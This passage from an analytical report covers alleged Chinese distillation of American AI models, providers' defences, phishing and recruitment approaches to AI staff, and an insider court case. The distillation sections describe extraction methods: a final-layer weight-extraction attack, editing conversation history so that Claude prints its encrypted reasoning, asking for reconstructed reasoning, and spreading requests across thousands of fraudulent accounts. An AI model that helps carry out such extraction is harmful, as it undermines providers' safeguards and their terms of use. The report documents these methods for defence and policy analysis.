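OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. A provider can make it far more expensive by reporting scores that customers' adjustments don't affect. Even a successful attack recovers only the weights in the final layer, which number about 102 million in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers.

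### How distillation works

Distillation copies behaviour instead of weights. The stronger model is the teacher and the one in training is the student.

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as fixing software bugs, and prepares many tasks that require it.
2. The teacher answers them, and the developer saves the answers along with any reasoning the teacher reveals.
3. The developer discards bad answers, for instance by running each program to see whether it works.
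4. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote.
5. The developer tests the student and prepares more tasks of the kinds it still fails.

In the fourth step, training reduces the average of the following quantity over all the tokens in the saved answers:

loss = −ln p(teacher's token | the task and the tokens before it)

Suppose a student model learning to write contracts assigns a probability of 0.1 to the word "seller" at a point where the teacher model wrote it. The loss for that token is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.5. The two models can have entirely different designs because the student learns only from text.

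The teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Training a student model does not always require much data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

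The most valuable part of a model's output is often the reasoning it writes before its answer. Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese account of the company's results, students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The difference of 43 problems measures what full reasoning adds to a summary, so it doesn't show how much distillation improved the students overall.

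### What Anthropic found in its logs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

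| Company | Exchanges | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically censored topics | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, using tools and computers | Metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
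| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

The average is small:

16,000,000 exchanges / 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

Anthropic did not state how long the campaigns lasted. If they lasted 100 days, the average account sent about seven requests a day. A limit of 100 requests per account per day would not have affected such an account, but it would have interrupted an honest programmer whose coding agent sends 100 requests in an afternoon.

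Some accounts must have been much busier than average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so even with 999 it would have sent an average of about 3,400 requests through each. A per-account limit might have caught these accounts, but a collector can respond by opening more. Anthropic found one reseller managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

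The provider therefore has to compare accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, but the prompt becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts with matching payment details or coordinated timing.

A provider's logs can show how many accounts took part, how much material was requested and how similar the requests were, but not what happened to the answers. Someone who requests solutions to 50,000 programming problems may be training a rival model, building a small model for internal use or comparing several products. Each provider's logs also cover only its own service, so a collector who divides the work among four providers will look smaller to each of them.

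A provider usually can't identify the company behind the accounts from its logs alone, because a reseller's customers share the reseller's payment details. Anthropic matched its logs with staff profiles, product plans and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch is good evidence that somebody was choosing targets deliberately, but any attentive competitor could have done the same.

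Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It described the kinds of evidence it had but did not publish the underlying records. It competes with the companies it named, and it used the disclosure to argue for stricter export controls on chips. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the Senate there is strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models. This testimony supports the general claim, but not the count for any one company.

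### From the White House memorandum to the joint advisory

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. CNAS (2026), a report by a Washington research organisation, quotes the memorandum's finding that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Kratsios on these entities' use of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", which is the same order of magnitude as Anthropic's figure.

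In the memorandum, the government promised to warn American companies, let them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The State Department also sent a cable telling diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. TechRadar reports that the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would worry China's AI companies.

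The NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed on 8 September with a joint advisory, AA26-251A. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The table combines details from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

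| Company | American models it allegedly targeted | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Several versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3, including legal knowledge and reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Training Kimi K2 and K3, including coding and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Improving Qwen's customer service and work as an agent |
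| MiniMax | Claude Code, other Claude products and Gemini | Training its M2 model |
| StepFun | Several versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Improving Step 4's coding and work as an agent |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing reasoning |

The six companies allegedly sent requests simultaneously through the model developers' own APIs, cloud companies that offer the same models, and intermediaries that remove identifying information. They also used unauthorised resellers, which the agencies call "transfer stations", and shared bulk subscriptions among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, software moved the requests to another. The agencies wrote that the companies did this to "avoid single-point detection", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

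The advisory partly covers the same events as Anthropic's post, including the 24-hour switch to a new Claude model, and points to companies' own disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The agencies may have confirmed these reports from secret sources, but a reader can't count the post and the advisory as two independent observations. Secondary accounts have also introduced mistakes. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the switch to Moonshot, whereas Anthropic and SecureWorld attribute it to MiniMax.

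The published summaries don't date the allegation about DeepSeek precisely enough. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the models on SecureWorld's list of targets, only the GPT-4 models are old enough to have helped train the original V3 or R1. Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out later in 2025, so their answers could only have helped train later versions.

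The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. In its technical report, DeepSeek had limited the figure to the official training run and excluded earlier research. The agencies are right that the figure understates the total cost, but they did not estimate how much distillation saved, and SecureWorld points out that they presented no independent accounting.

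The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they followed the usual scale for American intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. Awareness is a much weaker claim than direction, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice, which goes further than the quoted wording.

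The documents Reuters reviewed help explain how both descriptions arose. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a manufacturing policy package that supports distillation as a way to make AI cheaper. The government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

### China's reply and the dispute over results

China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims "unfounded accusations or smears". Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment.

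The commerce ministry gave a more detailed reply, which Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies distil Chinese models. Whether the two practices are comparable depends on each model's terms, since Chinese developers often publish weights for others to build on.

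Distillation is an ordinary technique. Developers use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and researchers use it to study how models learn. The American agencies acknowledged this and objected to the scale, the false accounts and the breach of providers' terms. But CyberScoop notes that some American companies are themselves being sued by writers, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission.

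People who agree that distillation took place disagree about how much it achieved. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before imposing new restrictions on AI models.

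The number of requests doesn't show how much distillation improved a model. A few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a student model a new way of working, so DeepSeek's campaign may have mattered even though its 150,000 exchanges made up less than 1% of Anthropic's total. They were still about 14 times as many as the examples in the Shanghai project. A convincing test would train the same student model twice, with and without the distilled data, and compare the results, but only the accused companies could run it on their own models.

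Weaker evidence comes from what happened after American companies introduced defences against distillation in autumn 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed person attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.AI had been relying on answers from American models for at least part of GLM-5.5.

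However, on 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, adapted from an earlier 750-billion-parameter model. The company credits a change of architecture with making it perform as well as models roughly three or four times its size, which fits the argument that engineering matters too. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, so later delays will be hard to attribute to the loss of distilled data alone.

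### Intelligence collection or breach of contract

A company that accepts a provider's terms and then breaks them to copy the provider's model has breached a contract, and it may also have collected intelligence. The campaigns Anthropic described were covert and systematic, with targets chosen according to what a decision-maker wanted to build. The usual definition of intelligence collection doesn't require the collector to work for a state. But "espionage", the word in the Washington Examiner's headline, suggests a government operation, which the public evidence doesn't establish.

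The label affects who can respond. If this is a contractual dispute, the provider can close accounts and sue for damages. In court, it would have to show that a particular company controlled the accounts, and that company could challenge the logs. A lawsuit would be the best public test of the evidence so far, but it may not happen. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law provides a clear basis for a claim.

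If distillation is a threat to national security, the government can share intelligence with the providers, complain to Beijing or restrict the trade of the companies responsible, all without proving a case in court. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), as of mid-October the United States had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. The Entity List is its main list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions.

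China has taken an intermediate position in private. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese regulators at a July meeting in Chengdu defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against anything that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no firm commitment, and for them, too, any action would depend on what counts as theft.

The national security argument mostly concerns what happens after a model is distilled. The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese research in which distilled models are already used, or might be used, for surveillance, military and cyber operations. CNAS adds that AI systems are beginning to speed up their own development, so a copied ability could help to produce the next one. Anthropic worries that companies release distilled models without adequate protection against misuse. These are reasons for a government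 to care about distillation, but they don't make a company's product development a state intelligence operation. Armies can also use models that were developed without distillation.

A definition of espionage that includes sending a model many questions to learn how it behaves would cause problems for safety researchers, journalists and independent testers, who do something similar every day. False identities, evasion of bans and the training of a competing product distinguish the alleged campaigns from this work better than the number of questions does.

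### Defences and their cost to honest customers

Providers can look for accounts that behave unlike a person or an ordinary business. The agencies' warning signs include one account used from many network addresses, activity around the clock, and new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. Paganini warns that a company with many developers sharing accounts could also show these signs.

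Anthropic uses a classifier to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and 许 reports that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service that receives 10 million legitimate requests a day could block up to 10,000 of them by mistake. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that such classifiers block, to make repeated attempts expensive. This means customers also pay for legitimate requests that are blocked by mistake.

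Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the three categories distillers had exploited most often. Students and small companies are likely to find the checks hardest to pass, because they have fewer documents proving their identity. When a provider closes a reseller's accounts, the reseller's genuine customers can also lose access.

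The agencies recommend that providers change their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Distillers who knew about the change would switch accounts. A provider might give less detailed reasoning or vary the style, so that the answers make poorer training data. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to know. The agencies want providers to inform legitimate researchers, but a provider first has to recognise them. An independent tester mistaken for a distiller could publish results for a deliberately weakened model.

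Hiding a model's reasoning protects the data that student models learn from best. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to API customers only in encrypted form, and customers send it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some customers got around the encryption by editing the earlier conversation so that Claude would print the hidden text. The API now rejects a request if anything before the encrypted reasoning has changed, unless the customer agrees to remove that reasoning. This check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August on several other models.

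Honest developers also edit conversations, for instance to shorten a long one or to give an agent a new tool. They now have to rewrite their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, and continuing without it can use many more tokens. Anthropic offers its own tools for both kinds of edit, and points out that leaving conversations unchanged makes better use of caches and so costs less.

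OpenAI has made a similar change. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in the company's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is about to do something destructive. Providers could show a summary instead, but it may leave out the step where the agent went wrong.

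Encryption also can't stop a collector from asking for a new explanation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such a reconstruction may differ from what the model originally wrote, but it can still teach a student model to work step by step. A provider can't refuse all such requests, because pupils and programmers ask for explanations all the time.

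Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have reduced the data that distillers obtain by about 90 to 99%, but calls the evidence early. The estimate can include only extraction that Anthropic detects. Suppose distillers had been obtaining 80 units of data that Anthropic detected and 20 by a method it hadn't noticed. If the new methods cut the 80 to 2 and left the 20 unchanged, Anthropic would measure a fall of 97.5%, but the true fall would be 78%. Z.AI's reported delay suggests that the reduction is at least partly real.

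The defences cost Anthropic money as well. The company reports that it closed tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Anthropic argues that this lost revenue gives every provider a reason to do nothing, and that distillers will move to whichever capable model has the weakest protection. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and intermediaries to share what they know about suspicious accounts. SecureWorld points out that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have. If companies do share this information, a customer whom one provider wrongly suspects could lose access to several services at once.

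## Reported online approaches to people who build, run and study AI

Collectors use false identities to approach people as well as to query models. An engineer can explain things that aren't in a model's answers, and an adviser on AI policy may know what a government plans to do next. Most public evidence of online approaches comes from security companies, official warnings and employers, while face-to-face approaches and insider cases appear mainly in court records.

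### How an approach usually runs

Suppose a collector is interested in Tarnfield Robotics, the imaginary drone company whose adverts, code and conference talks pointed to a naval customer. The paper on spotting small boats names two engineers, and one of them mentions freelance work on a public profile. A consultancy writes to praise the paper and offers $400 for a short report on cameras at sea. If the engineer accepts, the consultancy may next ask about Tarnfield's own tests or send a link to a "shared folder" that prompts for a password.

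| Stage | What the collector does | Where someone could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Looks for a person whose job gives access | Almost nowhere, because reading a public page leaves little trace |
| Preparing | Learns the person's interests from papers, talks and posts | Almost nowhere, though an employer can check what its staff reveal |
| First contact | Writes under a plausible identity and asks for nothing suspicious | The recipient, a colleague who got the same message, or the person whose name the collector borrowed |
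| Changing channel | Sends a link or document, or suggests an encrypted messaging app | The web address of the page, or the request to move |
| Collecting | Reads the account, or asks for more sensitive material | The employer's login records, or the drift of the questions |

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get a password or make someone open a malicious file. Email filters look for suspicious links and attachments, so they have little to detect in a first message that contains neither. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* describes a group that adopted this method in 2025. Its members posed as senior researchers from invented institutions and held long conversations with their targets before sending a malicious file. The security company Volexity, which discovered the campaigns, calls this "rapport-building phishing".

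### TA419 and the AI policy experts

The best-documented approach to people who study AI comes from a group that the email security company Proofpoint calls TA419. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the first public report on the group, describes several campaigns in July 2026 against AI policy experts in the United States. From 8 July, TA419 sent emails in the name of Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office. It later used the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert.

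The emails invited recipients to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls and supply chains. Earlier, in February, TA419 had posed as a senior Anthropic employee in a similar email to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude" (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). The US military's use of Claude was controversial at the time, so an analyst could reasonably expect such a request.

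Anyone who replied to the July emails received a shortened link, which led through several redirects to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Clicking a document there opened a fake browser window, drawn inside the page, with a Microsoft login form.

The page passed whatever the target typed to Microsoft's real servers. If the password and the code from the target's phone were correct, Microsoft issued a login cookie, which went to TA419's server between the target and Microsoft. A one-time code therefore gave no protection, because the target was completing the second login step for TA419. Mascellino (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that TA419 had also written software that automatically ticked "Keep me signed in" to make the stolen session last longer.

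The group could have used such a cookie to open the target's cloud account, including any email and files in it. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, reports fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations. The targets worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Proofpoint concluded that the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone".

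Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft. Otto (2026) points out in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that Proofpoint named no victims and did not state whether the group got into any account. Reuters found one of the targets, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler thought the email from "Parker" was slightly off, asked others in the field about it, and realised the sender was an impostor. Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message. These two accounts independently confirm that somebody was impersonating Parker, but they do not identify the impersonator.

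### Why Proofpoint calls the group China-aligned

Proofpoint based its attribution on TA419's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. It has tracked the group since at least April 2025 and reports that the group has approached people at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan. The group has also registered web addresses that resemble those of the Heritage Foundation, the World Economic Forum and the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association.

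The infrastructure is better evidence that one group ran all these campaigns than that the group is Chinese. Markovic reports that TA419 usually registers its domains through NameSilo and hides its servers behind Cloudflare. Both companies have many legitimate customers, so these habits can identify a group only when combined with more distinctive ones. The login trick relies on a free program that anyone can download and modify.

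The targets point more clearly to China. A collector interested in Taiwan, Japanese security policy and American limits on AI exports is more likely to be working for the Chinese government than for most others. But Russia, the Gulf states and chip companies would also like advance notice of American export rules, and a careful impostor could choose targets that match China's interests.

"China-aligned" is also a weaker description than "Chinese spies", the phrase in Markovic's headline. Proofpoint thinks the campaigns probably contribute to Chinese intelligence gathering, but it did not directly link them to the Chinese government. China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

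Some groups may work under contract. *Tall Tales* (2026), a study by the non-commercial research group Citizen Lab, assesses that one China-linked phishing group probably only breaks into email accounts. It suggests that the group may be a civilian contractor whose clients or partners do the rest. If so, even the people who send the phishing messages may not know what the stolen information is for.

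Proofpoint sells protection against phishing, so it has a reason to choose alarming cases and dramatic titles. But inventing a campaign would be risky, because it publishes technical traces that competitors can check. The larger problem is that Proofpoint mainly observes email sent to its own customers. If TA419 had written to 50 people, and Proofpoint protected the employers of one in five of them, Proofpoint would have seen about ten. The figure of fewer than ten targets is therefore a minimum.

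Attribution is more convincing when observers with different kinds of data reach the same result. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of UTA0388, the group Volexity had described, and of another group that Proofpoint tracked. At least one ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. This connects the accounts to the phishing much more firmly than a similar writing style would. To connect both to a government, OpenAI relied on a judgement that the activity fitted Chinese intelligence requirements.

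The style of an approach is weak evidence of who is behind it because many groups borrow identities. In July and August 2025, a group that Proofpoint calls TA415 posed as the chair of a House committee on competition with China, according to Security Affairs' *China-linked APT41 targets government, think tanks, and academics*. The Hacker News' *Mysterious 'SmudgedSerpent' Hackers Target U.S. Policy Experts Amid Iran–Israel Tensions* (2025) reports that a previously unknown group approached academics and foreign policy experts that same summer with messages about Iranian politics.

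### Recruiters, consultancies and research funders

A collector who hires an expert doesn't need the expert's password. On 3 June 2026, the domestic security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the Five Eyes partners, published a joint bulletin about Chinese military intelligence officers who pose as recruiters. FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets* describes the process:

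1. The recruiter advertises for a foreign policy or defence analyst on a site such as LinkedIn, Indeed or Upwork, and ranks the applicants by their likely access to sensitive information.
2. In a video interview, the recruiter may ask about contacts in government.
3. The applicant writes a trial report, for instance on international trade.
4. The recruiter explains that the client needs more privileged information, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app.
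5. The applicant receives between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone they have never met.

Applicants may not notice when ordinary consulting becomes espionage. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) reports that by the time people become suspicious, they have often already shared information they would otherwise have withheld. The information doesn't have to be secret. CSIS's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) explains that recruiters press applicants for "non-public" material, including unclassified information on government policy, which an intelligence service can combine with more sensitive reports.

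The method has also changed. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that recruiters have placed thousands of job adverts and are moving away from writing to targets directly, so the targets now make the first contact. Advice to distrust unexpected offers is less useful to someone who applied for the job. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated" and said the Five Eyes are the world's largest intelligence network.

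The bulletin doesn't mention AI staff, but its list of people at risk covers some of them because it includes academics, think tank employees and anyone with links to defence or economic policy. An engineer who trains commercial models and has never worked with a government fits that list poorly. CPNI's British guidance, *Think before you link*, is more relevant to that engineer because it warns people in companies and universities who have access to commercially sensitive technology or research. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Avoiding Employment Scams* (2026) also warns that foreign intelligence services pose as employers to reach people in science and technology, among other fields.

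MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has warned about online approaches to several groups. In November 2025, it alerted members of parliament and their staff to Chinese "headhunters" on LinkedIn. In February 2026, its director general, Ken McCallum, briefed the heads of more than 70 universities and again mentioned approaches through professional networks, according to The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat* (2026). He had spoken about technology workers in October 2023, when he described attempts on an "epic scale" to obtain trade secrets through sites like LinkedIn. Fudzilla's *Chinese spooks use LinkedIn to nick Brit tech* lists AI among the fields McCallum considered most at risk and reports his estimate that 10,000 British businesses were at risk. Packaging Gateway's *Over 20,000 UK businesses at risk of Chinese espionage, warns MI5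 chief* gives twice that number in its headline. Neither figure shows how many AI workers were approached.

In the warning that most directly concerns AI researchers, MI5 told universities on 30 September 2026 to review any work with the China General Technology Research Institute. It accuses the institute of funding research that improves the spying abilities of China's Ministry of State Security. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 academics with links to Britain had worked on the institute's projects, in fields that included AI, cybersecurity and hidden messages. MI5 accepts that many acted in good faith and that some may not have known who was paying. Those who continue now risk prosecution under the National Security Act 2023. China calls the accusation "imaginary and purely fabricated". If MI5 is right, the ministry was buying tools for its own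 intelligence collection rather than trying to learn a company's secrets.

These warnings draw on secret material that security companies don't have, but they contain few facts outsiders can check. The Five Eyes agencies write that they have identified people who took part and that this led to prosecutions, dismissals and lost security clearances, but they give no figures.

### Applicants under false names

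False applicants want a job and the access that comes with it, unlike false employers, who want an applicant's knowledge. According to Constantin, Anthropic reports such applicants in its stock-market filing and warns that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Checking identities at hiring therefore isn't enough. Anthropic's sentence about the false applicants gives no number, country or motive.

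North Korea runs the best-known scheme of this kind, in which North Koreans apply for remote technical jobs under invented or stolen identities. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that a group it calls Jasper Sleet uses AI to get hired, stay hired and misuse its access. Such groups study job adverts to learn which skills and phrases employers want, and find out which tools people in an industry use, so that an invented candidate sounds experienced. They then use AI models to help write the false biography.

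In July 2024, the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The applicant had passed video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4's security staff became suspicious when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software, and they cut off the laptop's access. The company reported no loss of data.

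American officials have long said the scheme's main purpose is to earn money for North Korea's government. Someone who wants only a salary has good reason to do the work competently, hold several jobs at once and avoid attention. Someone collecting intelligence is more likely to open files unrelated to the job. Their applications look the same, so an employer usually can't tell them apart until they have started work, and the number of false applicants doesn't show how many are spies.

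The motive can also change. A worker who took the job for the salary still has access to the company's code, and the people who receive that salary may later ask for a copy. A dismissed worker may also threaten to publish the code. An employer should therefore apply the same checks to every applicant, but an analyst measuring espionage needs evidence of what the worker looked at or took.

### The harm of suspecting people by nationality

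Watching staff of Chinese origin more closely would mostly put innocent people under scrutiny. Employers may be inclined to do it because American and British warnings mostly name China. In an invented example, a company has 4,000 employees, 800 of them born in a country known for espionage. Four employees are passing on secrets, and two of them are among the 800, so the rate in that group is four times as high as among everyone else. If the company investigates all 800, it investigates 798 innocent people and misses the other two insiders.

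Nationality is a particularly poor way to spot the approaches described in this section. The Five Eyes bulletin is about Chinese officers recruiting citizens of the five countries. TA419 used the names of well-known Americans, and the North Korean at KnowBe4 posed as an American. An employer that relaxed its checks for people who seemed to be local would have made all three approaches easier.

Suspicion also discourages people from reporting approaches. An engineer with family abroad may be more vulnerable than colleagues to pressure from a foreign government, and so have more need of a security team they can trust. If they expect a report to get them investigated, they have good reason to keep quiet. Some would choose another employer or country, and the company would lose their work even though no spy was involved.

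In February 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of espionage and research fraud cases. The official in charge found no sign that prejudice had driven the department's decisions, but concluded that grouping cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. An employer can avoid creating a similar perception by basing checks on access and behaviour. Everyone who can copy model weights would face the same vetting, and an unusual download would lead to the same questions whoever made it.

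### Defences for individuals and employers

Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which would stop the kind of login theft TA419 attempted. A passkey is a secret key that stays on the user's device or in their password manager and works only with the web address it was created for. When the user logs in, the real service sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the address of the page requesting the login. A fake page has a different address, so the device won't produce a signature that Microsoft would accept, even if the page fools the user. The employer also has to turn off password login, or a collector can ask for the password instead. Passkeys don't protect against malicious software that copies cookies from the computer, or against an expert who willingly writes a report for a fake consultancy.

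Checking through a second channel works against both kinds of impostor. The recipient of an invitation can call the supposed sender on a number they already had, not one from the suspicious email, or ask a colleague, as Engler did. The check also alerts the person being impersonated, who can then warn others. An unknown consultancy is harder to check, but an applicant can ask who the client is and refuse to continue without an answer.

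NZSIS advises people not to mention a security clearance or sensitive government work on their profiles. AI researchers can only partly follow this advice, because they need to publish under their own names and strangers often have good reasons to write to them. They can still avoid naming the unreleased project they work on.

Employers can make false applications harder by checking identity documents in person, confirming that the person who starts work is the one they interviewed, and sending equipment only to a verified address. Candidates who live far away will find these measures inconvenient, and some small companies can't afford them. Limiting what new employees can open helps even when the checks fail. According to Constantin, Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter. Anthropic combines vetting and access limits with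 monitoring for signs of insider risk. Monitoring can reveal unusual copying, but it also records the private mistakes and complaints of honest staff, so the company needs rules about who may see the results.

Easy reporting costs little compared with the $500,000 that companies pay some former intelligence officers, according to Ma. Easy reporting matters most in campaigns as small as TA419's, where each organisation may see only one or two emails and nobody can recognise the pattern until the recipients compare them. The Five Eyes agencies tell people to contact their employer's security office, but a freelance analyst doesn't have one and would have to go to the police or a security service.

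Someone who has already sold two harmless reports to a fake consultancy has the most useful information, including the recruiter's messages and payment details, but also has the most to fear from the prosecutions and dismissals mentioned in the bulletin. An employer that promises not to punish people who come forward early and honestly is more likely to hear from them before they sell a third report, though it can't promise anything on behalf of prosecutors.

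## Court cases and official counts

Two prominent cases of alleged collection inside AI companies have reached American courts. One ended in a conviction in January 2026, and the other has not gone to trial. In both, defence lawyers could challenge the evidence, which nobody could do with Anthropic's logs or Proofpoint's attribution. But a court decides only whether prosecutors have proved their charges, which may not specify who the information was for.

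### The conviction of Linwei Ding

According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from the company's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described the supercomputers that train and run Google's large models, including its own AI chips, its GPU systems, a high-speed networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The trade secrets covered this infrastructure rather than model weights, so they were useful mainly to someone who wanted to build a similar machine.

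In about June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

Google took about 19 months to notice the first uploads. According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding had pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google first became suspicious in December 2023 because of a separate upload he made while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He resigned later that month, and Google learned that he had presented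 himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. It then searched his network activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

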